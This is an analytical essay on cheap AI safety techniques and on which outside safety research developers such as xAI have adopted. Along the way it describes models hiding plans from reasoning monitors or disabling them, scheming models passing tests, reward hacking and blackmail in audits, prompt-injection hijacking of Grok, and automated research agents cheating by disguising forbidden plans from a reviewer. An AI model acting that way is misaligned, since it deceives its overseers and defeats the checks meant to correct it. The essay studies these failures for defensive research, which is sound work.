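A sceptical commenter on Shlegeris's post objected that almost any useful measure would disrupt other people's work. The commenter thought Shlegeris greatly underestimated how complicated large software systems are and how many constraints their owners face. Even a technique that runs by itself can create extra work, the commenter argued, because someone may have to answer questions about how the system works. Another reader agreed, adding that in a company where people move on as soon as something barely works, any change needs a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

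Someone replied that the ten would mainly work on the company's internal use of AI, not on complicated public products like Google's. The objector still made an exception for monitoring after the fact, which would probably add little work and which the team could combine with other analysis the company wanted anyway.

The objection is persuasive about C, the time and risk involved in adopting a technique. C is never zero, because installing even a free technique takes time and might break something, so a company won't adopt a technique merely because it is harmless. But the objection doesn't show that C always exceeds the gain. The exception for monitoring suggests that outsiders should try to build a tool that reads records the company already keeps and also finds wasted computing power or failed tasks, which someone at the company would be glad to know about. Shared software partly avoids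 the problem, since refusing updates also creates work for the company.

The objection is stronger at a bottom-tier company than it was for the ten. They could have spent a month adapting a tool and persuading colleagues to put up with it, but an engineer with other duties might spend only an afternoon on it.

### Copying a method without understanding it

A company can adopt a technique and still be no safer. PyTorch's safer loading function had a serious fault, recorded in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). Before version 2.10, an attacker could design a file that corrupted the computer's memory even when the protective setting was on, and might then have been able to run any code. People who relied on the setting had reason to think they were safe from such attacks. Experts found and repaired the fault, but only users who installed the new version got the fix.

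A safety technique for AI can fail less visibly. Suppose a developer copies a monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and raises an alert when they seem to be planning something forbidden. The number of alerts annoys a manager, so an engineer trains the next model to avoid them. The alerts stop, but the model may have either stopped misbehaving or learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning. The monitor's inventors would have known not to train against it, but the engineer had no reason to read that warning in the instructions. OpenAI accidentally made a similar mistake, even though it has staff who know the danger.

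A copied technique can also fail because the developer's models differ from the ones the inventors tested. A commenter on Shlegeris's later post warned that many monitors are vulnerable to attack and that AI agents are getting better at hacking. A monitor that worked on last year's open-weight model might miss an agent that can disable it, and the company would see few alerts whether the agent was behaving well or had disabled the monitor.

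Inventors can reduce this danger by including a test with the technique. For example, a monitoring program could regularly insert records of known misbehaviour into the data it checks and stop running if it failed to flag them. This would catch a broken installation, but not a new kind of deception. Shlegeris recommends techniques that work even when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. He prefers control partly because outsiders can check it more reliably than they can check whether a model is aligned. Outsiders can check a closed company's control measures only with the company's permission.

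A technique that works can still lead a company to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a world in which every developer knows a cheap way to align most AI systems, but the systems are as dangerous as before because the companies have used the improvement to build riskier, more capable ones and get ahead of their rivals. A developer with a good monitor might likewise give its agents access to systems it would otherwise keep from them.

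The model that Robert Trager and four colleagues developed in 2022 has a surprisingly hopeful result for developers that care least about safety. A company that cares about safety may be holding back some performance, so a safety improvement lets it hold back less. A company that doesn't care may already be pushing performance as far as it practically can, so the improvement would only make its systems safer. This result depends on the limit to performance staying where it is, and the model leaves out the possibility that safety improvements encourage researchers to develop technologies that raise that limit.

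## Published low-cost techniques and what they achieve

Several published methods make a model safer at a small fraction of the cost of training it. Some come from universities and nonprofits, and others from rival developers, mainly Anthropic. They apply at different points in training, so some would require more work from a reckless developer than others.

In pretraining, the longest stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage with better or more specialised text. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. A safeguard added at an early stage must still work after all the later training.

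### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

A model trained on no text about biological weapons is less useful to someone who wants to make them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a way to filter such text out of training data. They had an AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and needed no further review. A small AI classifier could then check the rest and reject the ones that looked dangerous. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

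The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with a public test of harmless biology that stands in for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the multiple-choice version, so they also used a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version, and their knowledge of other subjects did not suffer.

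Filtering also held up unusually well under further training. Most safeguards added in post-training fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a competing safeguard.

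An attacker could still use more computing power, since the longest attack took 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get, because the public biology test and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment on the same released models. Researchers rescaled some internal weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged, then ran a short fine-tuning attack. Compared with the same attack without rescaling, the filtered model ended up 8.7 percentage points more accurate on dangerous biology, and the unfiltered model 17.3 points less accurate. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore an unreliable measure of what it has never learned.

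A more practical weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so an AI agent with a search tool could recover much of what the filter removed. Combining filtering with a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

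Filtering training data might work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. Both effects grew with model size, but even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

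*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training steps that push the model away from the unwanted text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

A developer has to filter before pretraining begins, so filtering cannot repair an existing model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality rather than safety, reports that large enough models can extract something useful even from very noisy text. A company running short of text might therefore object to losing 8% of its documents, though using a classifier to restore the harmless ones would reduce the loss.

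Filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it is much less effective at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can develop tendencies such as rudeness or deceit without any particular document. If so, filtering will not prevent scheming, though removing biology from the training data would still leave a scheming model with one less way to do harm.

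### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Model behaviour may respond better to added text, such as the friendly AI stories Silverbook published. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such text does get into the training data, and used some of his stories in part of the work.

The researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each give an AI two courses of action. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had AI models write thousands of documents about similar situations, such as news articles, research papers and stories. Often the AI in the document considers the bad option and rejects it. The documents made up about 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

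| Training data | Chose the bad option, questions with matching documents | Chose the bad option, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model did well on questions without matching documents, which suggests that it had learned more than a set of answers. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, so a developer doesn't have to search its data for every story about an AI that harms people.

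The effect survived ordinary post-training. After fine-tuning and further training on preferences between answers, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one, so researchers do not yet understand well how post-training changes the effects of earlier training.

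A developer can use this method without restarting pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from 1 billion extra tokens at the end of pretraining, half of them new documents and half a repeat of earlier text. They have published the documents, so a company could mix them in with little work. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by 2 points, from 49% to 47%, when the documents were added only at the end, and by 4 points when they were included throughout. The team lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

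They did not test reinforcement learning, which the leading companies use heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* has since examined whether the benefit lasts in more advanced models. According to a later review of the evidence by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, OpenAI's researchers found that the benefit tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and they saw no clear improvement in realistic tests.

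Anthropic has had better results. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about the principles it wants its Claude models to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the documents. According to Baines and colleagues, the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), found that some of these effects can last through reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different statement of how it should behave, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, which shows why such documents might matter.

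### How little it takes to undo the lesson

Baines and colleagues tested when the method breaks. In their main experiment, a model assigned crews to trading voyages. It was first trained on 190 million tokens about a charter that shares out the work fairly, regardless of price. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so either fairness or profit could explain the choice. In later tests where the charter and price favoured different crews, the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time.

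They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

Training a model on text about a rule, without fine-tuning it to follow that rule, was only partly effective. When fine-tuning covered just five of the charter's seven clauses, training on text about the other two raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. A model trained to reason before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

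These are artificial tasks, and Baines and colleagues mostly ran each experiment once. They also expect leading companies to have better methods. But the problem they found would be worst at a bottom-tier developer. At a company that rewards its agents for sales or finished tasks, the misbehaving agent could easily do best in 2% of examples, and without safety staff nobody would be looking for those examples. Outsiders who supply only the documents can't choose post-training to match them, as Anthropic can, so they have to hope that the rest of the training does not contradict the documents.

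### Inoculation prompting

Another method can be used even when some training examples are bad. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs by rewarding it whenever a program passes the tests. Some programs pass by cheating, for instance by giving the right answer only for the cases in the tests. The model may then learn to cheat more generally. Better checking would help but is expensive.

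Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, kept the bad programs in the training data but changed the instructions to ask for a program that worked only on the test cases. The model could then learn to cheat when asked, and the training pushed it less towards cheating in general. Nobody makes that request in normal use, so the cheating should mostly disappear. In four settings, the method reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the skills the researchers wanted to teach.

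They also found that the instruction which produces the most bad behaviour before training usually protects best, so a developer can choose one by trying several on the model first.

Inoculation prompting probably requires the fewest resources of the published techniques. It needs no extra data and hardly any computing power, only some added text in each training example. But somebody has to know what is wrong with the examples to write the right instruction, and has to write a new one whenever a later round of training rewards something new. Outsiders who publish training data could include the instructions with it.

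The protection can also be less complete than it looks. In a companion study to *Inoculation Prompting* from the same month, another team worked on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become broadly malicious after training on something narrowly bad, such as insecure computer code. (Alignment pretraining did not prevent it when Tice and colleagues tried.) The team trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models then behaved much better in the standard tests.

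*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and tested the result more widely. The inoculated model misbehaved again under several other standing instructions, including harmless ones. Businesses routinely write their own standing instructions for a model, so a developer that ran only the standard tests might sell a model that turned malicious for some customers.

### Open auditing tools

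Finding such hidden misbehaviour takes wider testing, which outsiders can do without the developer's help. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free program that automates much of this testing. A tester describes a situation in ordinary words. An AI agent then acts it out with the model over several turns, playing the users and imitating the tools, and the program scores and summarises what the model did. Anthropic says testing an idea takes only minutes of a person's time.

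In its first trial, Petri tested 14 leading models in 111 situations and elicited behaviours including deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with human misuse. The published assessments of DeepSeek's models barely covered misalignment, and a tool like this would let anyone with black-box access make a cheap first attempt at assessing it.

However, models may recognise the situations as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make the conversations more realistic. These should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

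Petri doesn't change a model, so there is nothing for further training to undo, and testers can run it again on each new version. But a careless developer might train its model to pass the tests. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to one of its tests greatly reduced attempts at blackmail but did not improve results on a separate held-out assessment. Outsiders therefore have good reason to keep some of their Petri scenarios private.

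### Automated researchers that produce the fixes

Outsiders are now also trying to automate the repair of faults that audits find. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) published an AI agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most thorough test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, work they did through an Anthropic fellowship programme.

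In one experiment, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it. After another AI model checked the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and code, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

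The score is the share of the gap between the original model and perfection that a method closes. For each benchmark it is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve any one of them. They excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

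| Fault | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | 79% |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The agents reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them, and sycophancy was hard to reduce. The gains held up on benchmarks the agents had never seen and mostly held up in Petri's conversations. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, in several cases from a different developer. In separate runs, 12 agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 spent a week on one with 72 billion, and both groups reduced the ten faults at the same time.

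Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' price advantage is clearer, at about $4 an hour in AI model fees compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 plus processor time, which a university group could afford.

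### What access the automated researchers needed

Outsiders could do all this themselves for an open-weight model. The agents used a commercial AI model, and the code and benchmarks are public. Each method comes as a program with a paper explaining it, so an engineer at another company could run it. This is close to a ready-made fix, and much more general than China Unicom's retraining of R1.

The agents had to train the target model and test the result dozens of times, which for a closed model takes either the weights or a developer willing to run the training. Chen and colleagues had such a developer for one experiment. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap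 on Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. Outsiders could publish a set of that size for anyone to use, but they could not have found this one without access to the unreleased model.

Outsiders might develop a fix on an open model and offer it to the closed leader. The results on larger models give some hope that it would transfer. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a leading developer would probably do next. The company could apply the fix after that training, but would have to remember to reapply it with every update.

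The study also gives outsiders a reason to keep publishing even if no employee of the leading developer reads their work. The agents relied heavily on existing research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and when the researchers removed the survey of earlier work, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. A company that used its own AI agents to fix a fault would benefit from outsiders' papers through them, but someone would still have to give the agents the task.

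That person would also have to watch for cheating, which the researchers found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

### How the techniques compare

| Technique | Cost to the developer | Main evidence | Cooperation needed | Largest model tested |
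|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Under 1% more computing power, and some lost data | Resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | High, before pretraining starts | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Adding text about good AI | Up to 1% more text, 2 to 4 points on capability tests | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, but 2% conflicting examples undid a similar method | Moderate, or none if the developer collects the text by accident | 6.9 billion for the main study, about 110 billion for the stress test |
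| Inoculation prompting | Rewritten instructions | Less cheating in four settings, but misbehaviour returned under some instructions | Moderate, and someone must know what is wrong with the data | GPT-4.1, size not published |
| Petri | None | Found misbehaviour in tests of 14 leading models | None for testing, but the developer must make any repair | Leading commercial models |
| Automated researchers | Small for one fix, repeated for each new model | Reduced ten faults by 26% to 96% of the possible gain | None for open models, high for closed ones | 72 billion, and an early Claude Opus 4.8 |

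### Models that can conceal their aims

All these results come from models that were probably not trying to hide anything, and most of the tests measure how a model behaves when someone is watching. A scheming model would choose the good option in a questionnaire, behave well in Petri's conversations and show an automated researcher no faults to fix. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak to scheme this way, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, so we can learn little from their good results about models that can.

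Some evidence already supports this objection. Baines and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Opus to chase rewards. It took destructive actions to get them, yet looked the same as an ordinary model in conversational tests. A milder case is Baines and colleagues' own model that kept praising the charter while choosing the cheapest crew.

Automating the research does not remove this difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when answers are hard to check, research contains systematic errors that nobody notices. Automated researchers with the same weights and training are likely to make the same errors, so a hundred agreeing studies might provide little more evidence than one. There is no good test for scheming, and Anthropic concluded from an earlier experiment with such researchers that designing good tests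 was now the main bottleneck.

The best reply is that some of the techniques act before a model has any aims to conceal. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that starts post-training with good tendencies may be less likely to pick up a bad aim early on and then protect it by pretending to be aligned. This is plausible and, if true, would be a strong reason to prefer early methods to later repairs. But they did not test it, and a few conflicting examples easily changed the model in the charter experiment, which is a reason not to rely on it.

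The reply is more convincing for filtering. Researchers can test what a filtered model knows without relying on its answers, by fine-tuning it on the forbidden subject and measuring how quickly it improves. A model that had hidden its knowledge should improve faster than one that had never learned the subject. Filtering is therefore the technique whose success is most likely to carry over to a deceptive system, though it limits only what the system could do and does not change its aims.

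For the other techniques, outsiders could make the test harder by starting with a model that has a hidden aim, as Anthropic's researchers did, and checking whether the technique removes the aim or only the signs of it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* predicts that automated researchers will be very useful for this kind of experiment, including work on detecting and preventing scheming. Researchers who plant an aim know what it is, so they can tell whether the technique removed it. But they can't be sure that an aim that arose by accident in a much more capable model would be as easy to remove.

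## What AI developers have taken from outside researchers so far

Developers already use a lot of safety research that began outside their companies. Even xAI, which probably has no serious safety staff, has borrowed tests, training methods and an auditing tool from outside researchers and rivals. Most of this borrowed work improved the product or took very little effort to use, and only some of it is relevant to loss of control.

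### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula that rewards the right thing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a table-cleaning robot that might score well on a simple formula for cleanliness without doing what its owner wanted. They traced some of the worry about misaligned AI at the time to this problem and offered their method as a step towards solving it.

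In their method, a person watches two clips of an AI agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices. The agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, while people go on comparing new clips. If the reward model gives clip A a total reward of a and clip B a total of b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

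P = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

If the totals are equal, P is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, P is about 73%.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. Most of the video games and simulated robot tasks took at most five hours of their time, and teaching a simulated robot a backflip took about an hour.

Five of the six authors worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, so the method spread from company to company rather than from a university. OpenAI later used people's ratings to train InstructGPT. In 2026, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still lists human feedback among the methods that teach Grok to refuse harmful requests. (SpaceXAI is the name xAI now trades under.)

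Developers had a commercial reason to adopt human feedback, since it made their models easier to use. It probably also reduces some misbehaviour, because people comparing answers will prefer those that follow instructions. But it rewards whatever looks good to people, and a scheming model would win those comparisons too. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new feedback throughout training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. A careless developer that collected all its comparisons at the start could lose this protection.

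### Tests of dishonesty and dangerous knowledge at xAI

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework that named outside tests of dangerous knowledge. These included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, and the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The draft left the limit for each test as "X%", with 15% as an example for VCT. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Grok 4 in July without publishing any safety tests, although it had promised openness about risk at a summit in Seoul the year before.

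A month later, xAI (2025) published the finished framework. Its benchmarks include MASK, which tests honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases and answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a private set xAI had written with the biosecurity group SecureBio. xAI kept VCT and WMDP on the list of benchmarks but set no release limits for them.

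The table gives xAI's published results. Higher VCT and WMDP scores indicate more dangerous knowledge in the models before xAI adds its safeguards.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, share of dishonest answers | 43% | 27% | 0.67% (regraded) | 1.90% (regraded) | None given |
| VCT, correct answers | 55% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% | 22% |
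| WMDP biology, correct answers | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 61% |

The tests were public, and an engineer could run them on a finished model without changing the product. Outside pressure probably also helped. xAI released the framework a month after the criticism of Grok 4. When xAI (2025) revised it in December, it kept the tests and stated that it complied with California's new transparency law. But the February draft shows that xAI already planned to use outside tests before the criticism.

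It is hard to find a decision that the tests changed. Grok 4 was already below the MASK limit, which a model could meet while lying in 49% of cases. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the later drop to 27% may have come from the model getting better at following instructions. xAI had also begun to penalise harmful behaviour during training, so its safety work may have contributed.

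The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is a little harsh, since a model that readily lies under pressure is harder to supervise. But a capable scheming model could pass MASK by telling the truth whenever it had nothing to gain by lying.

### Refusal training from OpenAI

xAI also borrowed training methods. To teach Grok 4.20 to refuse illegal requests, it first trained the model on examples that reason about its refusal policy. The company calls this "similar in spirit" to *Deliberative Alignment*, a 2024 paper whose authors include Saachi Jain, now OpenAI's head of safety. It then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests, so that the model would learn where to draw the line. For some subjects it used techniques like those in a second paper that Jain co-wrote, on giving safe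 answers instead of flat refusals.

xAI reported that Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful requests in chat, and with at most 2% when users tried jailbreaks. But as an agent, it complied with 30% of malicious tasks in one public test, and hidden instructions hijacked it in 33% of attempts in another.

These methods suit a company that wants fewer scandals without annoying its users, and xAI aimed to avoid refusing requests that were merely controversial. They mainly reduce misuse, and training a model to refuse to help criminals does not by itself teach it to accept being shut down.

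### Anthropic's auditing tool

Petri, Anthropic's free testing program, bears more directly on loss of control than anything else developers have taken from outside. Anthropic released version 2.0 in 2026, and by 7 April xAI was reporting results from an internal tool built on it. xAI's staff wrote the basic scenarios by hand, and the tool turned them into detailed situations that pressured Grok to misbehave.

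The audit tested for sabotage in scenarios that included evidence of extreme wrongdoing, such as a plan to flood a village. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of cases, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. But the audit also found that when the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of cases, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI attributed this to the model's greater obedience to such instructions, so better instruction-following may have both improved the honesty score and made misuse easier.

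Someone at xAI was testing for loss of control two months after the departures of February 2026, which is evidence against the claim that nobody there did such work. The company also gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok to check for deception and scheming. Good results need cautious interpretation, however, because xAI used an AI model to judge the behaviour it penalised in training, and Grok may have learned partly to satisfy that kind of judge. Grok's reasoning also showed suspicion of a test in 9% of the audit's cases, and xAI acknowledged that Grok might have had suspicions it did not express.

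The model card for Grok 4.6, published in August, reports no audit of this kind. SpaceXAI may have run one privately, but outsiders can no longer compare the results from one model to the next.

### The half of WMDP that xAI left out

*The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* introduced both a benchmark and a method of unlearning, which is training that removes selected knowledge from a model while trying to preserve the rest. xAI adopted the benchmark but apparently not unlearning. Its model cards describe refusal training, standing instructions and filters, none of which removes knowledge. Without its safeguards, Grok 4.6 answered 90% of the biology questions correctly, whereas successful unlearning should have brought its score close to chance.

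xAI's choice not to use unlearning makes commercial sense. Unlearning could damage related knowledge that paying biologists need, and SpaceXAI says it wants to preserve scientific uses of the model. A filter can block dangerous questions without making the model less capable. But filtering users' questions does little to stop a misaligned model from using the knowledge itself, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Unlearning might have done more to reduce the risk of loss of control than the test xAI adopted.

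### Whether exported methods speed up capabilities

Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful and therefore more profitable, which gave developers more reason and more money to build stronger ones. On this view, outsiders who give developers such methods may hasten the danger they want to prevent.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this view in *Safetywashing*. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A figure of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

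| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral judgements (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating a user's mistaken opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking dangerous biological knowledge (WMDP) | −87.5% |

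The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two tests of human preference behaved much like ordinary capability tests. People often prefer an answer because it is more competent, so a developer that rewards preferred answers is partly rewarding competence. The correlations don't prove, however, that training on preferences makes a model more capable.

Keeping the 2017 method secret might have delayed developers only briefly, because they had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots follow instructions and would probably have found another way. Nobody can test this, and even a short delay might be valuable to people who think safety research is behind.

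Outside researchers can choose which techniques to offer developers. Petri doesn't make a model more capable, and unlearning removes some of its abilities. But a reckless developer needs a business reason to adopt a technique, and the techniques with the strongest business case are often those that make the product more capable. Researchers who judged their work only by how many companies adopted it would tend to drift into capabilities research. *Safetywashing* offers a partial check, which is to measure whether larger models already do better on the problem the researchers want to solve. If they do, the developer will probably make progress on it without outside help.

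### Whether adopted benchmarks are decoration

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They found that around half of the safety tests they examined tracked capability closely enough to make this possible. For example, a company could train a larger model that scores higher on TruthfulQA and announce that it was safer. The researchers think companies are especially likely to do this under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.

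A developer can also use a test against its creators' advice. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions and a second set that gives enough information to answer. Its creators presented the second set as a comparison for the first. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the second set mostly reflect capability, with a correlation of 76.8%, but that Google DeepMind had reported them as a measure of safety.

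xAI's choice of tests holds up better. A company can't improve its WMDP result by making its model more capable, because more capable models know more dangerous biology. In the April system card, xAI also measured overconfidence with a method that Ren and colleagues recommend, since it barely tracks accuracy. The more serious complaint about xAI is that a sound test makes no difference if nothing depends on the result.

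In June 2026, xAI (2026) rewrote its framework. The new passages on loss of control and weapons refer to benchmarks without naming any, and they no longer include the limits on dishonesty and restricted answers. Two months later, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's thresholds on dangerous knowledge, but the new passages give no figures that a reader could use to check this.

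The company had also changed how it graded MASK, and no longer counted an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, because playing a role isn't lying, but it means the fall from 27% to less than 1% can't be used as evidence of progress. The two regraded results can be compared, and they show that dishonesty nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, though from a very low level.

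Safety tests run mainly for show can still help outsiders. xAI published tables showing that Grok 4.20 had become easier to misuse and that Grok 4.6 knows more than most experts about handling viruses. Critics had no such figures before 2025. A company that publishes its results may also find the good ones worth advertising. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) publicised an analysis in which LatchBio, an outside firm, found Grok 4.6 the best model tested at refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing routine work.

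Companies prefer to advertise tests on which their models do well. Outsiders benefit only while a company keeps publishing its poor results in the same form, and xAI's changes show how quickly it can stop. Outsiders can protect themselves by keeping their tests public and running the original versions on each new model.

### Rival companies as exporters

xAI's most substantial borrowings came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports Shlegeris's suggestion that careful companies should consider doing safety research for others to import. Rivals can develop a method on models much closer to the leader's than a university can. They also have engineers who can turn it into a finished tool, and Petri reached xAI within months.

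But OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of xAI when it copied them. In the bottom tier, the strongest company would have to adopt research from weaker ones. A follower expects to learn from the leader and saves money by copying it, but a leader has less reason to think that a rival with worse models has solved a problem the leader will soon face. The leader may be right to doubt it, since a method that works on the weaker model could fail on the stronger one. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* raised a related worry, that an irresponsible company might be sceptical of evidence about risk from research done elsewhere.

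The trailing company can reduce this problem by testing its methods on models of several sizes and publishing the trend. It can also concentrate on work the leader would otherwise have to pay for. Another commenter on the same post argued that techniques matter only if developers deploy them in time, and so had more hope for weaker, cheaper safeguards than for stronger, more expensive ones. This gives a trailing company a reason to finish and publish a simple monitor now rather than spend two years on a better one.

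### Stopping and exporting the results

An alignment roadmap written to accompany *AI 2040* considers a much more drastic form of export. The roadmap, a self-described very rough draft, is meant for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to 12 months. One option is for this company to stop making its models more capable and let a competitor overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety research and preparation for handing control to AI, then give the results to whichever company eventually hands over control. Giving up so much would also show governments and competitors that the company meant its warnings.

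The roadmap says company politics would very probably prevent this, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. It also says competitors could plausibly fail to implement the exported techniques properly, but warns that this second argument may be self-serving. A company that wants to keep its lead has an interest in believing that nobody else could be trusted with its safety research.

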